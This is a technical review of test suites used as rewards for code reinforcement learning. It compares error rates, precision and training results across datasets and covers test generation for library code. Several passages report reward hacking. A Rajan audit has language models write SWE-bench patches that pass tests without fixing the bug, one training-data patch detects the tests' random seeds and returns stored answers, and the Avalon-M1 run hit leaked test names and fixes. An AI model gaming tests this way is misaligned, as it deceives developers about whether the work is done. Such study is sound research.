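Wang and colleagues count usable problems instead of averaging error rates, which suits a developer who wants to know how many problems remain after discarding those with bad tests. Even the smallest version of CodeContests+ leaves over 80% more usable problems than CodeContests, with a quarter as many tests. The count includes some problems whose tests passed by luck, because a problem needed only ten correct and ten wrong submissions to enter the study. A suite that accepts 80% of correct programs overall has a 38% chance of accepting at least nine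 in a sample of ten.

The number of problems that pass the thresholds can also rise while the average TPR falls. Wang and colleagues found that more problems passed as they added tests. When Cai and colleagues tested the same suites, going from the 1x to the 5x version raised the average TNR from 86.0% to 89.4% but lowered the average TPR from 85.7% to 83.8%. For example, if extra tests raise a problem's TNR from 88% to 92% and lower its TPR from 100% to 97%, the problem now passes a threshold of 90%, although its tests reject more correct programs than before.

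The figures for CodeContests-O come from the published paper and match the second of three revision rounds in an earlier preprint. The third round reached a TPR of 89.37% and a TNR of 90.89%. The published paper's abstract gives leads of 4.30 points in TPR and 8.78 in TNR over CodeContests and CodeContests+. Judging by the preprint's table, the TPR lead is over the 3x version of CodeContests+ and the TNR lead is over CodeContests. Compared with the 5x version of CodeContests+, the published suite gains 5.5 points in TPR but only about one point in TNR, with 40 tests per problem instead of 97.

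### Why one suite gets several scores

The next table compares different teams' measurements of the same four suites. Each cell gives the TPR and then the TNR, in percent. The column for He and colleagues covers human submissions and gives only the TPR, which they call recall. *CodeHacker* reports separate figures for problems where comparing outputs is enough and problems that need a special checker.

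| Suite | He and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | *CodeHacker*, outputs compared | *CodeHacker*, special checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 86.3 / – | 53.7 / 92.3 | 85.2 / 81.5 | 99.0 / 76.3 | 84.7 / 77.7 |
| TACO | 80.8 / – | 73.1 / 88.5 | – | 96.5 / 83.7 | 82.7 / 85.5 |
| HardTests | 93.0 / – | 74.2 / 87.9 | 68.1 / 89.2 | 98.3 / 79.3 | 86.6 / 75.4 |
| CodeContests+ | – | 68.4 / 91.4 | 83.8 / 89.4 (5x) | 96.0 / 85.7 | 96.6 / 84.0 |

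Such gaps are too large to be random error. Zhou and colleagues report that CodeContests rejects 46.3% of correct programs, with a margin of error of 0.3 points. That margin matches a calculation that treats all 97,994 correct submissions as independent. Submissions to the same problem share tests, so the true margin is larger, but it would be only about 1.1 points even if all submissions to a problem always got the same verdict.

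Much of the disagreement comes from whether a team tested the suites as released or cleaned them first. *CodeHacker* took 2,000 problems from CodeContests+, removed every input that its corrected validators rejected, and used its corrected checkers where needed. The validators accepted 71.4% of the tests in CodeContests, 81.8% in TACO, 97.3% in HardTests and 99.7% in CodeContests+. The scores after this cleaning mainly show how well the valid inputs separate right programs from wrong ones. If a quarter of problems need a special checker, the two figures for CodeContests combine to a TPR of about 95%, compared with 54% in Zhou and colleagues' test. Zhou and colleagues blame many of the wrongful rejections they found on invalid inputs.

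A test suite's accuracy also depends on its checkers. He and colleagues give the example of AtCoder problem ABC117A, which asks for the quotient of two integers and accepts an error of up to 0.001. A program by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B prints the quotient correctly to ten decimal places. TACO has no special checkers and compares outputs as text, so it rejects the program. It is fair to count this error against TACO for someone who plans to use it unchanged, but the error isn't evidence about the quality of TACO's inputs.

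Cai and colleagues measured a TPR of 85.2% for CodeContests and found that checkers raised the TPR of every suite they compared. Wang and colleagues, using nearly the same problems and labels, found over 4,000 problems on which CodeContests accepts at most 10% of correct programs. Even if it accepted every correct program on the other 6,166 or so, its average TPR across problems would be at most 65%. Missing checkers could account for at most about 2,500 of the 4,000 problems, and repairing those would raise the limit to 87%, just above Cai and colleagues' figure. Checkers could therefore explain the gap, but only if nearly all problems with several valid answers were among the 4,000.

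Cai and colleagues' choice of submissions probably contributes too. They dropped correct submissions that failed any example test, which raises the TPR by removing some programs that fail because of the test machine. They also dropped wrong submissions that did not run successfully on the example inputs, which lowers the TNR by removing programs that are easy to catch. Averaging may also matter. If the team pooled all 11 million submissions, popular problems would count for more than in Wang and colleagues' sample, which has at most 200 submissions per problem.

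The recall of 86% to 90% that He and colleagues report for CodeContests is harder to explain. CodeContests covers very few AtCoder problems, so they had to re-implement AlphaCode's mutation procedure for the 653 AtCoder problems in their main comparison. More than half of the "CodeContests" results on programs by language models therefore come from tests that are not in the released dataset. But recall was also 86.3% on the human submissions, which all belong to Codeforces problems. Who wrote the programs doesn't seem to matter much either, since recall was between 86.0% and 89.6% for all three models and the human contestants. The choice of problems is also a weak explanation, because both He and colleagues' Codeforces set and Zhou and colleagues' benchmark consist of problems that several datasets share.

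The way He and colleagues obtained labels should, if anything, have lowered recall for the models' programs. On Codeforces, they submitted 50% of the programs for problems where the three suites disagreed, but only 5% where the suites agreed. Suppose all three suites accept 900 of 1,000 correct programs, and one suite accepts half of the 100 disputed ones. That suite's recall is 95%. Sampling at these rates gives 45 undisputed and 50 disputed programs, of which the suite accepts 70, or 74%. The protocol description mentions no correction for this. Differences in time limits, output comparison or dataset version may explain the rest of the gap, but the published accounts don't show whether they do.

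Results for HardTests show how much the test environment may matter. Cai and colleagues measured a TPR of 68.1% for HardTests and suggest that its focus on edge cases makes it reject valid solutions. *CodeHacker*'s result makes that unlikely for most problems, since 98.3% of correct programs passed the valid inputs in HardTests on problems where comparing outputs is enough. *CodeHacker* also reproduced Codeforces' official compiler setup. HardTests contains many large inputs, and a correct program can run out of time on them on a slower machine. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* reports that slow correct programs got inconsistent verdicts on different judging platforms. It therefore checked its tests only with programs from the fastest part of the runtime range, where results were stable.

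Finally, the labels contain errors. *CodeHacker* treats a TPR near 99% as inflated, because official tests accept some faulty programs that a stronger suite should reject. An audit of AtCoder submissions found hundreds of such programs, so even a perfect suite would score below 100%. But a bad input or a tight time limit can also lower the TPR. *CodeHacker*'s experts inspected 600 of its new inputs and found them all valid, though these inputs targeted officially wrong programs. Confirming that label errors explain a lower TPR would require inspecting the officially correct programs that the new suite rejects.

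### A low false positive rate is not enough

In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, CodeContests accepts fewer wrong programs than any of the other three older datasets, yet its verdicts agree least often with the official ones:

| Suite | Agreement (%) | False positive rate (%) | False negative rate (%) | False positive rate ÷ TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 72.9 | 7.7 | 46.3 | 0.14 |
| CodeContests+ | 79.9 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.13 |
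| TACO | 80.7 | 11.5 | 26.9 | 0.16 |
| HardTests | 81.0 | 12.1 | 25.8 | 0.16 |
| AutoCode | 91.1 | 3.7 | 14.1 | 0.04 |

A test suite that rejected every program would have no false positives and would still agree with half of these verdicts. For thousands of problems, the CodeContests tests reject nearly every program.

Suppose a suite rejects every program on a share *r* of problems, and on the others it accepts a share *t* of correct programs and a share *f* of wrong ones. With equal numbers of submissions per problem, its overall rates are

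TPR = (1 − *r*) · *t* and false positive rate = (1 − *r*) · *f*.

The unusable problems shrink both rates by the same factor, so their ratio is *f*/*t* for any *r*. If CodeContests accepts 95% of correct programs on its usable problems, then 1 − *r* is 0.537/0.95, or about 57%. The false positive rate on those problems, *f*, would be 0.077/0.57, or about 14%, which is nearly twice the published 7.7%.

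The last column of the table uses this ratio. The four older datasets score close together, and AutoCode is well ahead. The ratio prevents a suite from looking stricter merely because many of its problems are unsolvable. Rejecting a correct program still matters, though, because it wastes a useful attempt.

*CodeHacker* calls this a masking effect, because invalid inputs make wrong programs fail and so hide how weak the valid inputs are. In CodeContests+, where nearly all inputs are valid, removing the invalid ones lowered the TNR on problems with special checkers only from 82.18% to 82.08%. The effect seems much larger for CodeContests, which accepted 22% to 24% of wrong programs after the same cleaning. That is more than the 14% estimated above, perhaps because invalid inputs also catch wrong programs on problems where most correct programs still pass, or because the two samples of wrong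 programs differ.

### Precision on easy and hard problems

Precision falls as problems get harder, even if a suite's error rates stay the same. In the table, AutoCode has a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 14.1%. At those rates, if a model writes 10,000 programs and half are correct, the suite accepts about 4,295 correct programs and 185 wrong ones, so precision is 96%. If only one in twenty is correct, it accepts about 430 correct programs and 352 wrong ones, and precision falls to 55%.

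| Share of programs that are correct | Precision with AutoCode (%) | Precision with CodeContests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96 | 87 |
| 1 in 5 | 85 | 64 |
| 1 in 20 | 55 | 27 |
| 1 in 100 | 19 | 7 |

When one program in twenty is correct, 55% of the programs AutoCode accepts are correct. Accepting every correct program would raise this precision only to 59%. AutoCode would have to cut its false positive rate from 3.7% to 0.5% to reach 90%.

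The errors also matter within each training group. Suppose the model writes eight independent programs for a problem, each with a 5% chance of being correct. At AutoCode's error rates, the suite accepts at least one program in 48% of such groups. In 38% of those, every accepted program is wrong, so training reinforces only wrong programs.

These calculations assume that the error rates stay the same on hard problems. They may not, since a weak model's attempts at a hard problem could fail in obvious ways, or they could contain slow methods that are difficult to catch. He and colleagues measured precision directly at different levels of difficulty:

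| Programs by | Suite | Easiest problems (%) | Hardest problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeContests | 92.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HardTests | 95.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 99.5 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | HardTests | 99.2 | 82.4 |

The choice of suite makes little difference on the easiest problems. On the hardest, about nine in ten of the small model's programs that CodeContests accepted were wrong, compared with fewer than half of those that HardTests accepted. The small model's figures for hard problems are imprecise, because recall was 90%, 95% or 100% with every suite, which suggests that the model wrote only about twenty correct programs for these problems.

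### AutoCode's 98.7%

Zhou and colleagues also tested AutoCode on 720 recent Codeforces problems, where 98.7% of its verdicts agreed with the official ones. They left no problems out, including the interactive ones that CodeContests+ excludes, in which a program sends queries to the judge and reads the replies. For each of the 720 problems, the suite judged 33 programs written by language models, a quarter of them correct.

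This is a better match for training than old human submissions, but the score is not directly comparable with the 91.1% on the larger benchmark, partly because the share of correct programs differs. With the error rates from the 7,538 problems, a sample in which a quarter of the programs are correct would give 93.7% agreement instead of 91.1%. The remaining five points come from a lower false positive rate (1.3% instead of 3.7%) and a lower false negative rate (1.2% instead of 14.1%).

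The recent problems and the larger benchmark differ in more than age. GPT-5 wrote the tests for the recent problems, and models wrote the programs. For the larger benchmark, o3, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote the tests, and people wrote the programs. Running GPT-5 on the older problems, or o3 on the recent ones, would show how much the stronger model contributed.

The abstract of Zhou and colleagues' paper compares their result on the 720 recent problems with a figure of under 81% for HardTests, which comes from the larger benchmark. On that larger benchmark, their method scores 91.1% and HardTests scores 81.0%. Zhou and colleagues say they could not run the earlier methods on the recent problems because the code for generating the tests was not public. The HardTests paper, by He and colleagues, now offers its pipeline for download, so at least that comparison should be possible.

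The remaining errors are concentrated in about 104 problems, with roughly three each. All 33 verdicts were right on the other 85.6% of problems, whereas only 65% would be free of errors if each verdict had an independent 1.3% chance of being wrong. A developer who could identify and remove the problems with errors would have an almost perfect reward on the rest, but finding them requires programs already known to be correct or incorrect.

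Even these low error rates don't guarantee high precision on hard problems. At these rates, precision is 80% when one program in twenty is correct and 43% when one in a hundred is.

### Teams that grade their own suites

Every team in these comparisons ranks its own suite first overall, though not always on every measure. In He and colleagues' own evaluation of HardTests, for example, TACO had higher precision on human submissions, at 81.5% against 79.1% for HardTests. In the comparisons above, AutoCode and CodeContests-O were measured only by their own teams.

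This pattern can arise without bad faith. A team knows which time limits and checkers its own tests need, and it fixes problems that show up on its own machines, but it doesn't take the same care with a rival's tests. The CodeContests-O suite was also refined using the same submissions later used to evaluate it.

*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* offers a more independent check, since it introduces no test generator. It reproduced five published approaches and applied them to new problems. With seven of the eight models in its main comparison, HARDTESTGEN's approach caught fewer wrong programs than a simpler one from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, which asks a model for random generators and edge-case generators. With GPT-4o, the model that He and colleagues used, the simpler approach caught 57.6% of the wrong programs and HARDTESTGEN's caught 50.6%.

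The result is limited evidence against HARDTESTGEN. The study used only programs that the official judge had marked as giving a wrong answer. It left out programs marked as too slow, which HARDTESTGEN's large inputs are best at catching. The reproduction of HARDTESTGEN also seems to differ from the original. Only 47.7% of the tests it generated with GPT-4o passed a check against eight correct programs, whereas *CodeHacker* found 97.3% of the inputs in the released HardTests dataset valid.

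## Does training on better inputs produce better models?

With an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO's advantages depend only on how many of a group's attempts pass the tests. If *k* of *n* attempts pass, each passing attempt gets the advantage √((*n* − *k*)/*k*) and each failing one gets −√(*k*/(*n* − *k*)). If all or none pass, every advantage is zero.

Take eight attempts at a hard problem. One is correct, one mishandles an edge case, and six are plainly wrong. The tests can err on either of the first two programs:

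| Verdicts | Correct program | Program with the edge-case bug | Each of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| The tests accept the bug | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| The tests reject the correct program | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both errors at once | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

A false positive gives a buggy program, or one that takes a shortcut such as printing memorized outputs, the same reward as a correct program. A false negative alone wastes the problem but doesn't reward a wrong program, because no other program passes. When both errors occur together, training pushes the model toward the bug and away from the correct program. A faulty reference solution can cause both errors, like the one in HumanEval that rejected 31 December.

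The formula also gives rare successes more weight. A false positive gets +2.65 if it is the only accepted program in its group, but only +1 if it is one of four. Training therefore reinforces wrong programs most strongly on hard problems, where precision is also lowest.

Theoretical work by Rad and colleagues, cited by Zhang, predicts that wrong answers disappear during training as long as the tests accept a larger share of correct programs than of wrong ones. All the suites compared in the previous section meet this condition on average, even CodeContests, but individual problems can still fail it, as in the last row of the table. In experiments that Zhang cites, random errors in up to 15% of verdicts did little damage, while systematic false positives deliberately added to arithmetic tasks slowed training in some cases and made it collapse in others.

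### CodeContests+ and HardTests

Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the tests from CodeContests and, separately, with those from CodeContests+. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning, and then used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces groups in which all attempts get the same reward. The scores are average pass@1 over 15 attempts on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems:

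| Tests used in training | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 95.8 | 78.6 | 32.9 |
| CodeContests+ | 96.5 | 81.2 | 34.0 |

These gains are small given how much the test suites differ. The weaker suite may have done so well because DAPO drops most groups from the 4,000 or more problems on which CodeContests rejects nearly every correct program.

The paper describes the training problems inconsistently. In one passage, both runs used the same problems. In another, the CodeContests+ run used only problems where its tests accept at least 90% of correct programs and reject at least 90% of wrong ones, while the other run used the original CodeContests. If the second description is right, the filter may account for part of the gain, because it removes problems with broken tests and probably also many with unusual input formats or several correct answers. A fairer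 baseline would filter CodeContests by the same rule, which requires no new inputs.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems found in both TACO and HardTests, changing only the tests between runs. They took the checkpoint with the best validation reward from the first 100 steps of each run and scored it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems. They also tried *rejection sampling*, which means fine-tuning a model on its own filtered solutions. To filter them, they used HardTests to sort the model's solutions to 4,989 problems into accepted and rejected.

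| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 38.48 | 56.19 |
| GRPO with TACO's tests | 36.95 | 57.14 |
| GRPO with HardTests | 39.42 | 64.76 |
| Fine-tuned on accepted solutions | 36.00 | 60.00 |
| Fine-tuned on rejected solutions | 34.00 | 54.92 |
| Fine-tuned on randomly chosen solutions | 32.75 | 57.14 |

With 105 problems, one percentage point is about one problem. Training with HardTests raised pass@1 by one problem over the untrained model, and training with TACO lowered it by fewer than two. The fine-tuning results suggest that such small differences mean little. Fine-tuning on a random selection of solutions, which included some correct ones, led to a pass@1 that was 1.25 points lower than fine-tuning on rejected solutions alone. That gap is probably noise, and the gain from HardTests is smaller.

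The pass@10 lead of about eight problems is more impressive. Whether it could be luck depends on how many problems only the TACO model solved, which can't be determined from the scores. If there were three, the other model alone would have solved about 11, and two equally good models would differ by that much about 6% of the time. This calculation ignores variation between training runs.

*CodeHacker*'s inputs, each built to break a particular wrong program, also helped in training. The paper describes training Qwen3-4B with DAPO on CodeContests+ tests, both with and without these inputs. On 287 AtCoder problems from LiveCodeBench, the model trained with them had the highest pass@5 at every difficulty level.

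### Two teams train on the same suites

The largest reported gain comes from Cai and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to Codeforces problems, then trained it with GRPO on six suites, in groups of four attempts. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* reports a similar comparison with the much stronger Qwen3-32B, in groups of eight. Its own suite, RobustTests, extends CodeContests+ with inputs that break faulty programs written by a language model. Three suites appear in both studies, so their LiveCodeBench scores can stand side by side:

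| Tests used in training | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 27.10 | – |
| HardTests | 26.54 | 65.25 |
| CodeContests+ | 29.61 (5x version) | 65.41 |
| Inputs written directly by a language model | – | 65.75 |
| CodeContests-O | 34.57 | 66.21 |
| RobustTests | – | 67.84 |

The two studies rank the three shared suites in the same order, but CodeContests-O leads CodeContests+ by 5.0 points in one and by 0.8 in the other. Inputs written directly by a language model did slightly better than CodeContests+, although they can't be very large.

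The choice of training problems may explain part of the difference. The 32B study used about 3,300 problems that the untrained model solved in 20% to 90% of its attempts, as judged by the CodeContests+ tests. A problem with badly broken tests would have had a success rate near zero, so this filter removed it before the study compared any test suites. Cai and colleagues trained on each dataset as a whole, and the datasets differ in more than their tests. HardTests has more than twice as many problems as CodeContests-O. These differences affect the comparison between CodeContests-O and CodeContests+ the least, because the two datasets are almost the same size and come from the same source.

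The headline gain of 9.52 points for CodeContests-O is over the fine-tuned starting model, which scored 25.05%. Some of that gain would have come from training with any reasonable test suite, and the improvement over the original CodeContests is 7.47 points. The trained model also beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's own tuned version, by 34.57% to 29.33% overall, but scored lower on hard problems, at 2.45% against 2.70%.

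The 32B study also tried a reward that tolerates a few bad tests. A program gets 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise 0.1 times the fraction of tests it passes. Suppose all eight programs in a group fail one invalid test out of 200. The correct program passes the other 199 and gets 0.0995, while the seven wrong programs each pass half the tests and get 0.05. After normalization, the correct program has an advantage of +2.65 and the others have −0.38, the same as if all the tests were valid.

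Normalization can also make this reward harmful, because if none of the eight programs is correct, the one that passes the most tests still gets a large advantage. The new reward raised the LiveCodeBench score from 67.84% to 68.39%, a difference too small to show whether the benefit outweighs this risk.

### A preregistered test of leaky rewards

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* directly tests whether false positives harm training. For the main analysis, Zhang preregistered the number of runs, the length of training and the criterion for success.

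Zhang trained five models with rewards from MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and five with rewards from the roughly 105 extra tests per problem in MBPP+. Within each set, the runs used different random seeds. Everything else was the same: Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, 250 training problems, GRPO with groups of eight, and 400 training steps. Zhang then scored all ten models on 292 other problems with EvalPlus's extra tests.

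The original tests accepted many incorrect programs. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and marked a problem as leaky if any program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, programs that passed only the original tests made up 45.9% of the rewarded attempts on leaky problems and 2.1% on the rest. This check takes little compute, and it predicted where training would reward incorrect programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across problems.

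Yet the models trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The upper limit is well below 1.5 points, which Zhang had set as the largest loss from training without the extra tests that would still count as minor. Scoring with the extra tests should, if anything, have favored the models trained on them. In repeat experiments with a DeepSeek and a Llama model of similar size, the average loss also stayed within the margin.

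In this experiment, weak tests mainly made training look more successful than it was. The models trained with the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward than the others, with no matching difference in skill. This differs from the usual claim that weak tests cause a model to learn to write wrong programs.

The reason may be that the original tests rewarded ordinary mistakes, and a mistake specific to one short problem presumably teaches a model little about the next. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, all the accepted programs were false positives, so training on those groups reinforced only mistakes. But false positives' share of the reward barely moved, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already made the same characteristic errors on most of the problems where false positives persisted. On the problem where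 false positives were most persistent, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another.

Longer training didn't change this. Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, three times with each set of tests, and found no growth in the share of false positives. The evidence is strong for the DeepSeek model, but a rise of about four percentage points could have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

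The result is less reassuring relative to the models' gains, which were 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about two points overall. The best estimate of the loss is a tenth of that gain, but the upper limit of the interval is more than a third of it. A loss of about three quarters of the gain would still have been within the 1.5-point margin.

Some of the extra tests are also faulty. Zhang audited all 2,821 apparent false positives from the Qwen runs and confirmed 47.6% as wrong programs, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. The others included correct programs that a faulty extra test had rejected and programs that failed only on invalid inputs. The experiment therefore compares a suite that accepts too many wrong programs with one that sometimes rejects correct programs. If those rejections made the second group of models worse, the harm from false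 positives is larger than 0.20 points.

On 47 held-out problems whose original tests leak, the Qwen models trained on the extra tests did 1.60 points better than those trained on the original tests, a hint that the original tests do some harm there. But with the DeepSeek models, the original tests led by 1.39 points, so this may well be chance.

### Why contest results may differ

MBPP is an unusually mild setting. Its problems are short, and slow programs matter little, though they are a large part of what contest tests must catch. A larger model trained for longer on contest problems might find and repeat mistakes that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never makes.

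The test suites in the contest comparisons also differ in how many correct programs they reject, not just in how many wrong ones they accept. TACO rejects about a quarter of the correct programs that GPT-4o writes, while HardTests rejects under 4%. CodeContests-O differs from the 5x version of CodeContests+ mainly in accepting more correct programs, and training on it produced a much better model in Cai and colleagues' experiment. Better suites may therefore help largely because they reject fewer correct programs, an effect that Zhang's experiment was not designed to measure.

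An experiment could separate the two effects by training on the same problems with two damaged versions of one good suite, one with invalid inputs added and the other with its most revealing inputs removed. None of these studies ran such an experiment.

The contest studies give no margins of error for their training results, but Zhang's repeated runs provide a rough standard for judging them. With five runs per suite, Zhang's gap was uncertain by 0.6 to 0.8 points in either direction, and the same variation would make it uncertain by roughly one to two points with only one run per suite. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' gains on easy and hard problems could be noise, and their gain on medium problems is borderline. The one-point spread among the four older methods in the 32B study could also be noise, and the lead of HardTests over TACO is borderline. Only Cai and colleagues' result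 is clearly larger than the uncertainty. Contest problems may well produce more variation than MBPP, which would make all these results less certain.

### Auditing the reward itself

Other researchers have looked for false positives without training a model. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix a reported bug in an existing Python project. A language model tried to write a patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the reference fix to see whether the two behaved differently.

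Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. These rates depend on the attacker as much as on the tests. Both models had seen part of the reference fix, and without it the newer model's rate fell to 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix also isn't always wrong, since a bug can have several valid fixes. With part of the fix visible, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 21.8% when only differences on inputs described in the bug report were counted.

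The first version of the audit, from June 2026, gave a rate of 28.6%, but running the patches showed that on three of the 14 flagged tasks, the supposed exploit was the correct fix.

Models that are trying to solve a task produce far fewer wrong patches than an attacker does. Rajan checked 873 solutions from the training data of an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. On inputs from the bug report, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. In a second training set the share was 5.4%. Some of these patches were deliberate shortcuts, including one that checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned stored answers.

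Repairing the tests created new errors. Of 105 model-written tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference fix. Adding the tests without first running them on the reference fix would have caught some wrong patches but also made the correct one fail. The audit contains no claims about how these errors affect a trained model.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, planted known faults in small programs that assign rewards, then tested them with wrong answers. The faulty code checker accepted 55.7% of the wrong programs because it ran only a few visible tests and counted a printed answer as a pass. In a typical run, it accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. That number fell to 26 when the checker had to check the returned value, and to zero when hidden tests were added as well.

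Ray also used two simple search methods to choose among fixed answer templates for arithmetic and formatting tasks. With the faulty checkers, the searches earned at least 97% of the possible reward while only 15% to 18% of their answers were correct. This confirms that repeated feedback can lead a search to exploit a loophole. But the templates already contained the exploits, and no language model took part, so the result doesn't predict how often real training would find one.

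Larger training runs do turn up loopholes. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a run on many collections of tasks. The team had audited these collections beforehand but still had to make 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during training. One public collection revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct fix in the project's version history. Better test inputs would not have closed either leak, because a model that copies the correct fix passes every valid test.

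## How well do these methods carry over to library code?

A contest problem specifies the format and limits of its input, and each run starts with no state left over from earlier runs. Library code rarely has either property. Its documentation omits many conditions, its functions take objects whose state depends on earlier operations, and whether a call is valid can depend on the calls before it.

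A small Python class shows all of these difficulties. It manages one day's bookings in whole hours:

```python
class Calendar:
    def book(self, start: int, end: int) -> int: ...  # returns a booking number
    def cancel(self, booking: int) -> None: ...
    def hours(self) -> int: ...                       # total hours booked
    def load(self, text: str) -> None: ...            # e.g. "9-12,14-17"
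```

Nothing here specifies what `cancel` does with an unknown number, so one correct version might raise an error and another might do nothing. A test that cancels booking 7 on an empty calendar would reject one of them, and a validator has no written precondition to check.

Some bugs also need several calls to show up. Suppose the reference solution numbers its bookings 1, 2, 3 and so on, while a candidate numbers each new booking by counting the existing ones and adding one. After a cancellation, the candidate can overwrite a booking that still exists:

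| Call | Reference: number returned, total hours | Candidate: number returned, total hours |
|---|---|---|
| `book(9, 10)` | 1, 1 hour | 1, 1 hour |
| `book(10, 12)` | 2, 3 hours | 2, 3 hours |
| `cancel(1)` | –, 2 hours | –, 2 hours |
| `book(14, 17)` | 3, 5 hours | 2, 3 hours |

The test should compare the hours and not the booking numbers, because a correct program may reuse the number of a canceled booking.

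### Building arguments and call sequences

Type annotations are the easiest starting point. Hypothesis, the Python library of generator combinators, can read them and draw an integer wherever a function expects an `int`. It can also build an object by first building its constructor's arguments. But the annotations of `book` don't include the rule that a booking must end after it starts. If both hours are drawn independently from 0 to 24, 52% of the pairs break this rule. The annotation of `cancel` helps even less, because the bug above appears only if the test cancels the first booking, and a random integer from 0 to 99 has a 1% chance of picking it.

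Randoop, a test generator for Java from 2007, instead grows sequences of calls:

1. Pick a method at random.
2. Take the object and the arguments from earlier sequences, or from a small stock of simple values.
3. Run the extended sequence.
4. If it runs without an error, keep it for further extension.

For a code reward, step 3 would use the reference solution. After the first two calls in the table, the sequence contains four hours and two booking numbers, all integers. If the argument to `cancel` is picked at random from these six, it cancels the first booking one time in six. If `book` returned a `Booking` object and `cancel` accepted nothing else, the chance would be one in two, so more specific types can express part of the precondition.

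Running without an error is only a rough test of whether a sequence is valid. If the reference solution ignores unknown booking numbers, step 4 keeps sequences that cancel booking 7 when no such booking exists, and a correct candidate that raises an error on them fails. If the documentation specifies an error for overlapping bookings, step 4 discards the sequences that would test for that error.

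Looking for errors on purpose carries the opposite risk. *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* describes a tool that learns from test feedback. On 20 open-source Java programs, it triggered up to twice as many exceptions as the best earlier method. In the paper's introductory example, the tool tests a function that computes the greatest common divisor of two positive integers, and learns to set the second number to zero, which crashes the function. Zero isn't positive, so a correct program may also crash on that input.

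### Learning valid inputs from existing code

A project's tests and the programs that call a function contain inputs that somebody considered valid. A developer can record the arguments while this code runs and use them as seeds for type-aware mutation. For the calendar, the recordings would show that bookings end after they start and that `cancel` receives a number from `book`. They would also supply objects in realistic states, which are hard to build from annotations alone. Mutation can still break these relations, for example by changing the start of the 9-to-10 booking to 10. Callers also tend to use a library in ordinary ways, so the recordings may contain few edge cases.

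When a function reads text, its source code can reveal the format. Bettscheider and Zeller (2025), in *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing*, present STALAGMITE, a tool that derives a grammar from a parser without any sample inputs. The parser must be *recursive-descent*, which means that it has one function for each part of the format. STALAGMITE runs the parser on placeholder characters and works out which real characters would lead to each successful outcome. To keep the number of paths manageable, it stops after a few rounds of each loop and a few levels of recursion. It records which function consumed each character, turns functions and loops into grammar rules, and generalizes the rules to any number of repetitions. From a C version of `load`, it might produce this:

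```
calendar → booking | booking "," calendar
booking  → hour "-" hour
hour     → digit | digit hour
```

The mined grammar generates `9-12,14-17`, but also `12-9`, because a context-free grammar can't compare two numbers. On parsers for formats such as JSON, the mined grammars were 99% to 100% accurate. The grammar-mining tool can't yet handle compilers or binary formats with length fields.

This accuracy is measured against what the parser accepts, which may differ from what the format allows. One JSON parser in the study accepts `{true: infinity,}`, which breaks the JSON standard in three ways: the key isn't a string, infinity isn't a legal value, and there is a trailing comma. If this parser were the reference solution, tests from its grammar would reject a parser that follows the standard.

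### Equivalence tests for repository functions

*R2E* (Jain, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 Turbo to generate tests for functions from GitHub repositories, with the original function as the reference solution. The model writes a *harness*, a test program that prepares whatever the function needs, calls both the original and the candidate, and compares the results. For a function that indexes folders of radio signals, the harness creates temporary folders, fills them with files, and compares the size and position recorded for each file.

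The team checked each harness by running it with the original function in both roles. When the function depended only on code in its own file, 52.4% of the harnesses passed, compared with 35.4% when the model also had to predict the outputs. When the function depended on other files, the pass rates were 35.0% and 30.7%. A reference solution therefore helps on library code too, but even with one, 48% of the harnesses failed for functions that depended only on their own file, and 65% failed for those that depended on other files.

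The failures show what makes library code harder. About 40% came from values or types the function couldn't use, 15% from badly formatted data, and 21% from files or other parts of the environment. The remaining quarter failed when the outputs were compared, even though both came from the same function. In Python, for instance, two separate `Calendar` objects with identical bookings count as unequal unless the class defines equality. Such a test needs a checker that compares the objects' contents.

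A harness that breaks an unwritten precondition can still pass this check, because a deterministic function gives the same result twice even on an invalid input. Running several independent solutions would catch some of these cases, as it does on contest problems, but a repository usually contains only one version of each function.

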